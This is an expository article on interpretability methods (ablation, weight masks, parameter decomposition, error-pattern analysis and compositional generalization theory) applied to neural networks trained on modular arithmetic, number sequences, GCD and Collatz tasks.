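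The network's embeddings contain true residues: the first principal component separates even numbers from odd ones, and the next two group numbers by remainder modulo 4. This differs from modular addition, where networks mostly did not use the divisors of n. A likely reason is that addition can be done on any circle, but only true residues repeat early enough in these sequences to be copied. For example, a wave at a frequency coprime to 2048 takes 2,048 steps to repeat.

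### Moduli that never appeared in training

In a harder version of the task, the modulus varied between sequences, and the researchers tested the network on moduli it had never seen. The network needed at least three layers for this. The one they examined had four, and its training data left out the moduli 1800 = 2³ × 3² × 5², 2048 = 2¹¹ and 2352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7². It had to work out the modulus from the sequence before it could identify the relevant residues.

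One head in the first layer attended almost only to the largest numbers so far. Its output was most similar to the embeddings of numbers just below the modulus, with a peak at 2033 when the modulus was 2048. Tao and colleagues give a hypothetical argument for how the network could get the exact modulus from this rough estimate. If the network has found that the lowest five binary digits can be copied, the modulus is probably a multiple of 32, and the first multiple of 32 above 2033 is 2048.

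They used patching to test whether later layers rely on the estimate. They ran the network on a sequence with modulus 1024, then copied this head's output into a run on a sequence with modulus 2048 and the same a, c and first number. The network then often predicted numbers below 1024. That alone is weak evidence, because about half of the numbers below 2048 are also below 1024. The comparison with other heads is more convincing, because patching those sometimes disrupted the predictions but never caused a similar shift.

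The same experiment allows a stricter test. Since 1024 divides 2048, the two sequences agree in their lowest ten binary digits at every position and can differ only in the highest. If the head supplies only the modulus, patching it should change a correct prediction of 1500 to 476, which is 1500 − 1024. Checking the exact answers would show whether the patch changed only the modulus or also damaged the lower digits.

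### Removing the heads for each prime

Other heads in the first layer grouped numbers by remainder. One head used modulus 14, one used 4, one used 3 and two used 5. The researchers overwrote one head at a time and scored each digit of the residues separately.

| Modulus | Remainder by which the removed head groups numbers | Effect on the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Modulo 3 | Base-3 digits much worse; base-2 and base-5 digits intact or slightly worse |
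| 2352 | Modulo 14 | Base-7 digits lost; base-2 and base-3 digits worse but above chance |
| 2352 | Modulo 3 | Clear damage, greatest at the digit for 3 |
| 2352 | Modulo 2 | Performance collapses |
| 2048 | Modulo 4 | All digits fail |
| 2048 | Modulo 3 | Slight gains for some digits at early positions, little harm elsewhere |
| 2048 | Modulo 14 | Significantly worse, but still partly working |

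The best evidence for separate parts comes from modulus 1800, where removing one head mainly damaged one residue. For modulus 2048, every digit failed. This is consistent with separate parts, but it can't show that the damage was selective, because there is no second residue that could have survived. For modulus 2352, both base-7 digits failed together, but this doesn't show that the network has two parts for 7, since the higher digit depends on the lower one.

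The separation is only partial. A head that groups numbers modulo 14 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, so removing it should harm the base-2 digits too. That doesn't explain the harm to the base-3 digit, but a head in a later layer might. This later head looked back by multiples of 14 with modulus 2352 and by multiples of 4 with modulus 2048. Looking back 14 positions lets the network copy the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 7 at the same time. The remainders may therefore share the mechanism that chooses how far to look back, and damage to one could disrupt that choice for all of them.

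The overwriting method may have added to the damage. Tao and colleagues replaced every component of a head's output with a single number, the average over all sequences, positions and dimensions. They did this instead of zeroing the output to preserve the scale of the signal. But GPT-style networks usually subtract the average across dimensions before each layer, which removes any vector whose entries are all equal. If their network does the same, their method is equivalent to zeroing. Averaging each dimension separately would be safer. Patching in the head's output from a sequence with a different residue modulo 3 would be better still, because researchers could then predict which wrong digit should appear.

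### Scrambled sequences

A follow-up, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025), trained networks on permuted congruential generators. These update a hidden number by the same rule, but before producing an output they shift and rotate its binary digits, combine some with others, and discard part of the result. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses a generator of this kind by default.

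Transformers learned to predict several variants with moduli up to 2²², again for unseen values of a and c. Accuracy still rose in steps at powers of two, and attention in the first layer peaked at distances of 64, 128 and 256. But the scrambling makes the task harder. In the main variant studied, the context needed for 90% accuracy grew as ½√m, compared with roughly the fourth root of m for ordinary generators.

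The embeddings no longer grouped numbers by remainder. In a network trained on a variant that rotates the digits of its output, the first two principal components grouped numbers by how many zeros their binary forms have and how many separate runs those zeros form, neither of which changes when the digits rotate. So steps at powers of two don't imply that the network represents its inputs as residues. Scoring the output modulo 2 or modulo 4 would also make little sense here, because the scrambling mixes the hidden number's low digits with its high ones.

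Tao and Barkeshli also trained a network on several variants together and removed its heads one at a time. In the last layer, removing either of two heads barely affected the rotating variant but made predictions much worse for a generator that only discards the low digits. Removing either of two other heads showed the opposite pattern. These heads therefore specialize in kinds of generator, though the experiment doesn't show whether any head specializes in particular digits. An investigator who scored only residues would have missed this specialization. They leave a full account of the mechanism to future work.

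### Learning which weights to remove

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the component to remove. If a computation is spread over several heads, or occupies only part of one, removing a single head will give an unclear result. With learned weight masks, researchers don't have to guess where a part is, but they still have to specify what it does.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. They train the mask to solve one subtask while keeping as few weights as possible, so the remaining weights should be the ones the subtask needs. Inverting the mask deletes those weights. If the subtask has its own weights, the network should then fail at that subtask but still solve the others.

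In one experiment, a recurrent network and a feedforward network each added two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with different inputs and outputs for each pair. After the researchers deleted the weights for the first pair, the recurrent network got 2% of the first sums and 100% of the second sums right. The feedforward network got 20% and 94% right. The deletions were almost perfectly selective, even though both subtasks are the same function, because the networks had learned addition twice. Selectivity shows that two computations are separate, but not that they are different or that a network has reused a mechanism where it could.

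When a single network had to both add and multiply modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for each operation, the masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two tasks share weights depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on whether their functions are similar. They also found weights specific to single classes in networks that classify small photographs. Deleting the weights needed only for aeroplanes made the network mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

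Csordás and colleagues also studied SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a series of moves. They first trained networks on all kinds of commands, then learned masks on subsets that left out certain combinations. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, even though the subsets contained enough information to work out all the rules. They infer that the networks had learned weights for particular combinations. In one case, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the "jump" move.

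In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied masks to larger networks, including the image network ResNet50 and the language network BERT-Small. In a typical task, the network picked the odd one out of four images according to a rule with two conditions, such as one shape being inside another and touching it. The researchers learned a mask for each condition, then tested the network with only the weights that mask kept and with those weights removed.

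Many, but not all, of the results were consistent with separate subnetworks. For a rule about number and contact, the network seemed to use a small group of weights for contact and weights spread throughout the network for number. Three results, including the one for number, were also no better than those from randomly initialized networks. A mask selects from millions of weights, so it can sometimes form a subnetwork that the original network never used. Lepori and colleagues therefore recommend testing control networks as well as ablating subnetworks.

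Some researchers have trained image networks without dropout because dropout makes a network more robust to the removal of subnetworks. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, dropout encouraged neurons to form separate groups, but it may also make this separation harder to detect by training the network to work without any one group.

Masks could also be used to look for residues. For a network trained modulo 15, the subtask "residue modulo 3" can be defined by adding up the probabilities of the five answers that share each residue. But a network with frequencies 1, 2 and 4 could also solve this subtask by keeping a whole circle, so the investigator must check that the surviving weights get the residue modulo 5 wrong.

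Two subnetworks that pass their tests may still not be separate. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several near-copies of a whole network would preserve its predictions without usefully dividing it. It therefore trains masks both to perform well and to overlap as little as possible. This is a sensible guard against copies, but it could miss two parts that use different directions in the same neurons. Csordás and colleagues note that their method has a related limit, because inverting a mask is informative only if the subtasks use entirely different weights.

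### Splitting the weights without naming a subtask

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and writes this list as a sum of components. The network should need only a few of these components on any single input. The method doesn't require guessing where the parts are or what they do.

The research has moved from toy networks to a small language model in little more than a year. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reports that it recovered known mechanisms in several toy networks. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version that required less computation, but the networks it studied were only slightly larger. *Interpreting Language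 Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

In the 2026 version, each subcomponent is a matrix that reads from one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output. A second network estimates which subcomponents matter for each word or other token. The method then removes those marked as unimportant, wholly or partly and in many combinations, and penalizes any change in the model's output. Some combinations are random, and an optimizer searches for others that change the output most.

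The test should require that the unimportant components can be removed in any combination without changing the output, because removing them all together is too weak a test. Suppose one component raises the score of a wrong answer and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. One could also pass the weaker test on every training input by inventing a component for each input that reproduces the right output and marking everything else as unimportant. This would reveal nothing about how the network works, and the stricter test rules it out.

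The decomposition of the language model has about 10,000 active subcomponents, and an average of 205 matter at each position. Many have a recognizable role, and those in the attention layers typically span several heads. For example, one pair makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Removing one member of this pair greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other subcomponents of the same kind hardly affected it. If the number-sequence networks also spread computations across heads, that could be another reason why removing single heads was only partly selective.

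The decomposition isn't fully faithful to the original model. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents marked as important, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, levels the original model had reached after only 8 to 12% of its training. They also searched for harmful combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 steps of search, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83, where 0 means identical probabilities. After 320 steps, it was 40.2, so some of these combinations matter a great deal.

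Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a determined search can exploit noise that would never matter in practice. They also can't yet say how much robustness is enough. They doubt that the subnetworks found with learned masks in earlier work would still function if the deleted weights were only partly removed, since mask training never tests for this. They did not rerun those experiments to check.

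Residues pose a more basic problem, because the method relies on different inputs using different components, and a network with an exact-remainder solution modulo 15 needs both residues for every sum. The method might merge the two parts. One participant in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* accepts that it would have trouble separating circuits that are all in use at every position of every text. It might also divide the parts too finely, since a neuron that responds only to sums with residue 2 modulo 3 is needed for just a third of the inputs. In either case, the investigator would have to group the pieces and test their effect on each residue.

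### When another component takes over

Redundancy can make a component look unimportant even when the network normally relies on it. This seems to be common in large language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Removing one neuron and seeing no effect is therefore weak evidence about whether the model was using it.

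It also helps to run the opposite test, which keeps one suspected part and overwrites all the others. In the exact-remainder network with frequencies 5, 3 and 6, frequencies 3 and 6 each preserve the residue modulo 5 when kept alone, which shows that they do the same job. With frequencies 1, 2 and 4, any one circle should preserve both residues, but its margin is small, and a real network may be too noisy to answer correctly from it. Such a failure therefore doesn't prove that the circle carries only part of the answer. The investigator should check which residues survive before deciding what the part computes.

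## Inferring the parts from the pattern of errors

Removing a part from a network makes it fail in a particular way. A network that never learned the part should fail in much the same way, so an investigator can infer what is missing from its ordinary mistakes, without access to its weights. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, used this approach to account for almost every answer, right or wrong, that a set of transformers gave.

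### Greatest common divisors

Charton's networks received two whole numbers up to a million, written as digits in some base, and had to output their greatest common divisor. The base-10 network was right on 84.7% of random pairs. But when Charton tested it on about equal numbers of pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100, it got only 13 of the 100 right. High accuracy is easy to reach on random pairs because two random numbers have greatest common divisor k with probability 6/(π²k²), so a network that always answers 1 is right 61% of the time.

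The 13 divisors were 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. All are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of the base, and you can tell whether one of them divides a number from the number's last digits. For any other divisor, the network almost always gave the largest of the 13 that divides it.

The greatest common divisor of 345 (15 × 23) and 480 (15 × 32) is 15. Their last digits are 5 and 0, so 5 divides both numbers, but 2 doesn't divide both because 345 is odd. The network has no part for 3, so it answers 5. For 270 and 480, the greatest common divisor is 30, and the network answers 10. In both cases the right answer is three times the network's answer, which points to 3 as the missing factor. When the right answer is 7, the network answers 1, and when it is 14, the network answers 2, so the ratio is 7.

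We can also describe the network as sorting pairs into classes. Pairs whose true divisor is 5, 15, 35 or 55 form one class, and the network answers 5 for all of them. This is the smallest of these divisors and the most common in training, so it is the best single answer for a network that can't tell them apart.

The base determines which divisors a network learns first. This table gives the best of six runs for each base.

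| Base | Prime factors | Divisors right, out of 100 | Accuracy on random pairs | Accuracy expected from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 61.8% | 61.3% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 9 | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 96.8% | 97.0% |

Each value in the last column is the sum of 6/(π²k²) over every k whose prime factors all divide the base. This equals 6/π² times the product of p²/(p²−1) over the base's prime factors p. Charton uses a different formula for bases with several prime factors, which gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15. The sum is much closer to the observed values, so the rule explains the networks' accuracy better than it appears to in Charton's own comparison.

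With longer training, networks given numbers written in large bases also learned primes that don't divide the base. In base 1000, one network correctly predicted the same 13 divisors after 84 epochs of 300,000 examples each, and its training loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By epoch 220 it correctly predicted 22 divisors, and the nine new ones were 3, 6, 12, 15, 24, 30, 48, 60 and 75.

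When the network learns to test for divisibility by 3, every existing class splits at once. Among the pairs that used to get the answer 5, those in which 3 divides both numbers now get 15, and the others still get 5. Charton compares this to a sieve. The simultaneous split is good behavioural evidence for a separate part, because we would not expect a network that memorized each divisor separately to learn 3, 15 and 48 at about the same time.

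The training data also affects which parts a network learns. When Charton made one-digit numbers as common in the training pairs as six-digit ones, the base-10 network learned 48 divisors instead of 13, and the best network in any base learned 73. Making large divisors more common as well raised the best result to 91. Repeating training pairs also helps. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained networks in base 1000 on about a billion examples. Networks trained on 25 million distinct pairs, each shown about 42 times, learned 62 divisors on average, while those given a new pair every time learned 27.

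When all divisors were made equally common, the base-10 network still sorted pairs into the same classes, but training no longer favored the smallest divisor in each class. At epoch 266 the network output 1 for every pair whose true divisor was 1, 3, 7 or 9. One epoch later it output 11 or 19 for these pairs, and an epoch after that it output 73. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%, while the number of correct divisors stayed at 14 or 15. An investigator should therefore record which inputs get the same answer, as well as which answers are right.

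### Collatz steps

A network that finds common divisors chooses among a small number of likely answers. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, applied the same method to a function with millions of possible values. It starts from an odd number n and replaces it with (3n+1)/2 for as long as the result is odd. It then halves the number until it is odd again. From 7 we get 11, 17 and 26, and then 13. If the first loop takes k steps and the second takes k′, the result is

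((3/2)ᵏ(n+1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′.

For 7, k is 3 and k′ is 1. The function comes from the Collatz conjecture, which states that repeating these steps from any positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

Charton and Narayanan trained one network for each base from 2 to 57, on odd numbers up to 10¹². Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. The networks for many odd bases ended at one of a few accuracy levels. Those for bases 15 and 17 both reached about 82%, and on 98% of a common test set they were both right or both wrong.

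The researchers then tabulated accuracy by the input's remainder after division by powers of 2. The base-11 network was right on at least 96% of inputs with remainder 1, 9 or 11 modulo 16, and on less than 1% of the others. All the networks learned such classes of inputs with the same remainder in the same order. As with the number sequences, the remainder is given by the input's lowest binary digits, so we can list the classes by their binary endings.

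| Newly learned binary endings | Share of odd numbers covered so far | Bases that stopped near this level |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 25% | 3 |
| 1011 | 37.5% | 11 |
| 1101, 00111 | 56.25% | 5, 13, 19 and others |
| 00101, 10011, 101111 | 71.9% | 21, 27, 31 and others |

These endings determine the loop lengths, k and k′. The length k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary, and Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits also determine k′. Each pair of lengths accounts for 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵏ′ of all odd numbers, so short loops are the most common, and the networks learned them first. In base 16 or 32, the last few digits of a number give its binary ending. In an odd base, the ending depends on all the digits, which is probably why networks using odd bases did worse.

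The wrong answers showed what the networks were doing on the other inputs. In base 27, a quarter of all answers were even, although the right answer is always odd. Even answers made up 88% of the errors, compared with about half if the network had been guessing. In about three quarters of the errors, the network had done the arithmetic correctly but stopped halving too soon, so its answer was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2 times the right one.

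For example, 213 leads to 320 in one step, and halving 320 six times gives 5. When the first loop has one step, the base-27 network can handle at most three halvings, so the rule predicts an answer of 40, which is eight times too large. For inputs with a familiar first loop and a second loop that is too long, about 99% of the answers fitted the rule.

If the first loop is too long for the network, the ratio also contains factors of about 2/3, because each missing step would have multiplied the number by about 3/2. In even bases, the networks usually missed the exact power-of-2 multiple by a small amount, because every answer in training was odd and they had learned to end on an odd digit. In base 26, the difference was 1, 13 or 169 in 80% of such errors. Together, these patterns account for 97% of errors on average.

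In the Collatz task, the second loop starts from the result of the first, so the networks don't factor the task in the strict sense. Regular errors show that a network can do one piece of a computation without another, but not that the pieces are independent. The tests for 2 and 5 in the divisor task are a better example of independent parts, because neither test needs the other's result.

### Working from errors to a missing part

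The two studies suggest a procedure that also works for other tasks:

1. Draw a large sample without duplicates, with enough examples of rare answers, and tabulate accuracy by the residues and divisors that could matter.
2. For each wrong answer, calculate its ratio to the right answer and its difference from it, and look for values that recur.
3. Propose the missing part, and turn the proposal into a rule that gives one exact answer for every input.
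4. Apply the rule to a fresh sample before running the network, and count how many of the wrong answers it names exactly.

Tabulating accuracy by case can reveal a part that several cases share, even when overall accuracy shows only a jump. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a network to find the remainder of aᵇ after division by c. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy rose from 20% to 100% for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92. We would expect this if the network had learned powers modulo 23 and combined them with remainders modulo 2, 3 and 4.

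The same study shows why duplicates matter. At an earlier stage, the network output 19 for all 10,012 test examples whose correct answer was 91. But only 512 of these examples were distinct, and in a larger sample without duplicates, its most common output was 1.

The useful comparison depends on the task. For addition modulo 15, ratios mean little, but differences that are always multiples of 5 suggest a missing residue modulo 3, as they do after an ablation. For number sequences, accuracy on each digit may be more informative. Sometimes the clue is a property that wrong answers share with the right one. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) describes earlier work by Charton on networks trained on matrix problems. The networks gave the right matrix in 92% of cases, but in 99% of cases their matrix had almost exactly the right eigenvalues, which are numbers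 that characterize how a matrix stretches space.

Researchers should compare the proposed rule with a simpler one on the fresh sample. In the base-10 divisor task, the answer 1 makes up about 72% of the errors on random pairs, so a rule that always predicts 1 would match most of them. A sample with equal numbers of each divisor is a fairer test. This precaution matters less in the Collatz task, because a rule is very unlikely to predict a twelve-digit wrong answer by luck.

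### Different internals, same errors

Suppose a base-10 network can detect only the divisors 1, 2, 5 and 10. It might test for 2 and 5 separately, or it might store one table with an answer for each of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Only the network with separate tests has factored the task. But both would give the same answer to every input, so no test of the outputs could distinguish them, as with the two skull networks of Kumar and colleagues. An ablation could distinguish them if it removed the ability to detect divisibility by 5 but not by 2.

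Charton's own results show that we can learn little about a network's internal workings from its errors. Transformers with 300,000 and 714 million parameters reached almost the same accuracy in base 30, and two kinds of recurrent network learned similar sets of divisors.

Some parts may never affect an answer. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained transformers to recognize squarefree numbers, those that no square greater than 1 divides, from their residues modulo the first 100 primes. They were right 70.64% of the time, compared with 60.79% for always answering yes. They probably did not reconstruct the number by the Chinese remainder theorem, because networks given residues modulo the next 100 primes did no better than chance, although those residues also determine the number.

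Most of the success came from parity, since about 81% of odd numbers are squarefree and only 41% of even ones are. Answering by parity alone is right about 70.26% of the time, and a network that received only the residues modulo 2 and 3 scored 70.1%. Adding the residue modulo 3 can't improve on parity because it never changes which answer is more likely to be right. About 61% of odd multiples of 3 are still squarefree, as are only about 46% of even numbers not divisible by 3. A network could therefore represent this residue and make exactly the same errors as one that ignored it. Only the probabilities it assigns to its answers would differ, so they are worth tabulating where they are available.

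Training a new network on the supposed part is also a risky way to test a guess about internals. Charton and Narayanan suspected that their networks first convert numbers to binary. They trained 108 networks to convert between bases and rejected the idea because only eight reached 98% accuracy. But networks trained to output only the two loop lengths never got past 25% in odd bases, although most of the same bases did much better on the full Collatz task. A network can evidently learn something as part of a larger task that it fails to learn alone. The Collatz networks also need only the last few binary digits, not the whole conversion. Charton and Narayanan say they don't know how networks in odd bases find these digits.

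Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on simple logic functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate circuit. In a network that computed "one or the other but not both", many different circuits reproduced the output perfectly. Two incompatible algorithms also passed a test based on activation patching.

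## Predicting and testing behaviour on unseen inputs

An explanation that fits a network's past errors may still fail on new inputs. The last step of the procedure is therefore to write down a prediction of what the network will do outside its training data, including which wrong answers it will give, before running it. Factoring implies different behaviour for each of the four kinds of new input.

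| New input | What a factored network also needs | Prediction that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar values | Every part has seen its own share of the input, and the network can produce the answer | Correct, or wrong only in the residue of a weak part |
| New value | An input format that shows where the value belongs | With abstract symbols, guessing |
| New modulus or rule | Parts that both tasks share | After a switch from 15 to 21, answers are right modulo 3 before they are right modulo 7 |
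| Longer sum | A step that the network can repeat | Accuracy falls with length, at a separate rate for each residue |

A network can't add a symbol it has never seen, but the single example 11 + 4 = 0 is enough in principle to place 11 on every circle. A network that adds on circles might therefore need little retraining, while a lookup table would need every sum that contains 11. To handle a new modulus, the network also needs information about its value. The transformers that Tao and colleagues trained on number sequences could handle unseen moduli because they could infer the modulus from the sequence.

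Splitting a sum by residue doesn't help a network handle longer chains of additions. If each addition succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 20 additions is right about 82% of the time. Length therefore needs its own tests. For example, *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) trains on networks of up to 32 linked calculations modulo 23 and tests on up to 128.

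### Multiplying the accuracies of the parts

Factoring is most useful on new combinations. Suppose a task has five parts, the network gets each part right on 95% of new inputs, and the answer is right only if all five parts are. If errors in the parts are independent, overall accuracy is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Separate computation doesn't guarantee independent errors. If five parts are each 95% accurate, overall accuracy is 95% when they always fail on the same inputs and 75% when no two ever fail together. An observed 77% is therefore weak evidence about independence, because it is close to the lowest possible value. Two parts that are right 60% and 50% of the time give a better test, because independence predicts that both will be right 30% of the time, and the possible range is 10% to 50%. Making this comparison partway through training, before the parts become accurate, can help.

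Multiplying the parts' accuracies to predict the accuracy of the whole also fails when easy and hard inputs are mixed. Suppose two parts are both always right on the same half of the inputs, and each is independently right half the time on the rest. Each part is right 75% of the time overall, so multiplying predicts that both will be right on 56% of inputs, but the true figure is 62.5%. It is better to multiply within groups of similar inputs and then average the results.

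The rule can explain why an ability seems to appear suddenly. If accuracy on five parts rises together from 50% to 95%, the product rises from 3% to 77%. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports sudden gains of this kind in image generators that had to produce new combinations of shape, colour and size. However, the paper defines accuracy on a combination as the product of three probabilities, one per property. The results can't test the rule because this definition already includes it.

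The rule can also fail badly. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), language models learned small skills separately, such as shifting a string of digits or swapping neighbouring ones. The models performed most skills almost perfectly on their own, so multiplying the accuracies predicted high accuracy for two in a row. When a model had to apply both in one call, mean accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with 88% to 100% when it wrote out the intermediate result and used a second call. These skills run in sequence, so they aren't parts in the strict sense, but the prediction fails for any network that can't combine the skills it has learned.

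### A training set of 25 pairs

For modulus 15, we can choose a small training set that covers every case of both subproblems. By the CRT, each pair of inputs corresponds to one entry in the addition table modulo 3 and one entry in the table modulo 5. The 225 pairs therefore fill a grid with a row for each of the 9 entries modulo 3 and a column for each of the 25 entries modulo 5, with one pair in each cell. A training set that covers both tables must include a pair from every row and column, so it must have at least 25 pairs.

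This minimum is achievable. Let r and s each run from 0 to 4, and choose a and b as follows, where ≡ means "has the same residue as":

- a ≡ r (mod 5) and a ≡ s (mod 3)
- b ≡ s (mod 5) and b ≡ 2r (mod 3)

| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 + 6 = 1 | 5 + 12 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 10 + 9 = 4 |
| r = 1 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 11 + 2 = 13 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 1 + 14 = 0 |
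| r = 2 | 12 + 10 = 7 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 12 + 13 = 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| r = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 13 + 6 = 4 | 8 + 12 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 13 + 9 = 7 |
| r = 4 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 4 + 11 = 0 | 14 + 2 = 1 | 9 + 8 = 2 | 4 + 14 = 3 |

Every number appears in first place, in second place and as an answer. The pair 7 + 11 isn't in the table, but a factored network has enough information to solve it. From 1 + 11 = 12, it can learn that residues 1 and 2 modulo 3 add to 0. From 7 + 1 = 8, it can learn that residues 2 and 1 modulo 5 add to 3. The only answer with residue 0 modulo 3 and residue 3 modulo 5 is 3.

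Training pairs can cover both small tables without covering every answer, so the two should be checked separately. For example, if b ≡ r (mod 3) replaces b ≡ 2r (mod 3), the 25 pairs still cover both small tables and every input number. But both residues of the sum now match those of r + s, which is at most 8, so the answers 9 to 14 never occur. A network with a separate output for each answer then has no training examples for those six answers, whether or not it splits the task into parts. A network that uses the same weights for its input symbols and its outputs might do better, because 9 to 14 still appear as inputs in training.

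The 25 pairs show what a factored solution could do. Whether training finds one has to be tested, and there are reasons to expect it won't. If the numbers are abstract symbols, the network starts with no information that 7 and 12 share a residue modulo 5. The pairs are also only 11% of the table, and small networks often need more than that to generalize at all.

Three comparisons would make a failure easier to interpret: a random set of 25 pairs, the same 25 pairs with each number given as its two residues, and a larger set with three pairs in each column. Of the 200 held-out pairs, 21 are training pairs with the two numbers swapped, so the investigator should score the other 179 separately.

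Success on those 179 would rule out a lookup table, but it wouldn't distinguish true residues from a redundant set of circles, since both give the right answers. Another test, which can distinguish them, holds out the 50 pairs in which one number has residue 1 modulo 3 and the other has residue 2. Every number and every answer still occurs in training. If the network has a part for residues modulo 3 that hasn't learned to add residues 1 and 2, it should fail on all 50 pairs, with errors that are multiples of 5. If that part adds on a circle, it may infer the missing sum and get all 50 right. In the simple model of the scores, errors of 5 are the least likely for a network with frequencies 1, 2 and 4, so repeated errors of 5 would be evidence against that solution.

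### What a fixed representation can and can't do

Researchers have proposed two theories of when learning extends to new combinations. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies kernel models, which transform the input in a fixed way and learn only the output weights. Very wide networks and networks that start with large weights behave approximately like kernel models. The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, as it does when each number has its own symbol.

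Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that such a model can fit any training data, but on a new input it can only add up one value for each of the input's components and one for each combination of them that occurred in training. For a new pair (a, b), the only combination is the pair itself, which did not occur in training, so the output is f₁(a) + f₂(b). The model therefore cannot solve some simple-looking tasks on new inputs, such as inferring that A and C are equivalent because A matches B and B matches C.

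It also rules out full success on the 25-pair example. Take six of the held-out sums:

- 0 + 5, 5 + 0 and 10 + 10, whose answer is 5
- 0 + 10, 10 + 0 and 5 + 5, whose answer is 10

Each of 0, 5 and 10 appears in first place once with the answer 5 and once with the answer 10, and the same is true in second place. Each candidate answer's score is one value for the first number plus one for the second. If we exchange the answers 5 and 10 in all six sums, the total score stays the same because we add up the same values. The right answer therefore can't score higher than the exchanged one in all six sums.

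A network that gets all 200 held-out pairs right must have changed its representation during training, so the theory does not cover it. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) shows that kernel machines can also learn modular arithmetic if they can adjust their features. These machines and two-layer networks both learned features with a circulant pattern, in which each row repeats the previous one shifted by one place. Networks learned much faster when their inputs had first passed through a random transformation with this pattern.

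Kernel models can have trouble even when the task is additive. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, each component has a hidden value and the target is the ordinary sum of two values. The training set contains every pair in which at least one component belongs to a chosen group of p components. If the average value is zero both in this group and overall, the model's answer on a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

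m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component. S is ½ if the representation doesn't encode particular pairs at all, and then m is 1. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is ⅔, so the model answers 2.67 when the sum is 4. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86. The model has found the right rule but gives part of the credit to memorized pairs, which can't help on new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

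The same shrinkage appeared in image networks that had to add the values of two pictures. In convolutional networks, the shrinkage was greater when the pictures were closer together, which makes the network encode them more as a pair, and smaller with larger training sets, as the formula predicts. In a second task, one component determined which of the other two mattered. When that component alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, the networks relied on it and did worse than chance on new combinations. The theory predicts the direction of these effects in deep networks, but not their size.

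### Do the training facts determine the answer?

A network can also fail because its training data allow more than one answer. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives an exact criterion for this in linear networks. Each item has a position, each relation is a displacement, and a fact such as "P leads to Q by relation x" requires P + x − Q = 0. Suppose that taking step x and then step y always has the same effect as taking step z. The network can infer this law, x + y − z = 0, only if some weighted sum of the training facts produces it. With the facts P + x = Q, Q + y = R and P + z = R, we can add the first two and subtract the third:

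(P + x − Q) + (Q + y − R) − (P + z − R) = x + y − z.

If the only examples of z connect other items, the positions don't cancel, and the training facts don't determine whether the law holds, however long the network trains on them.

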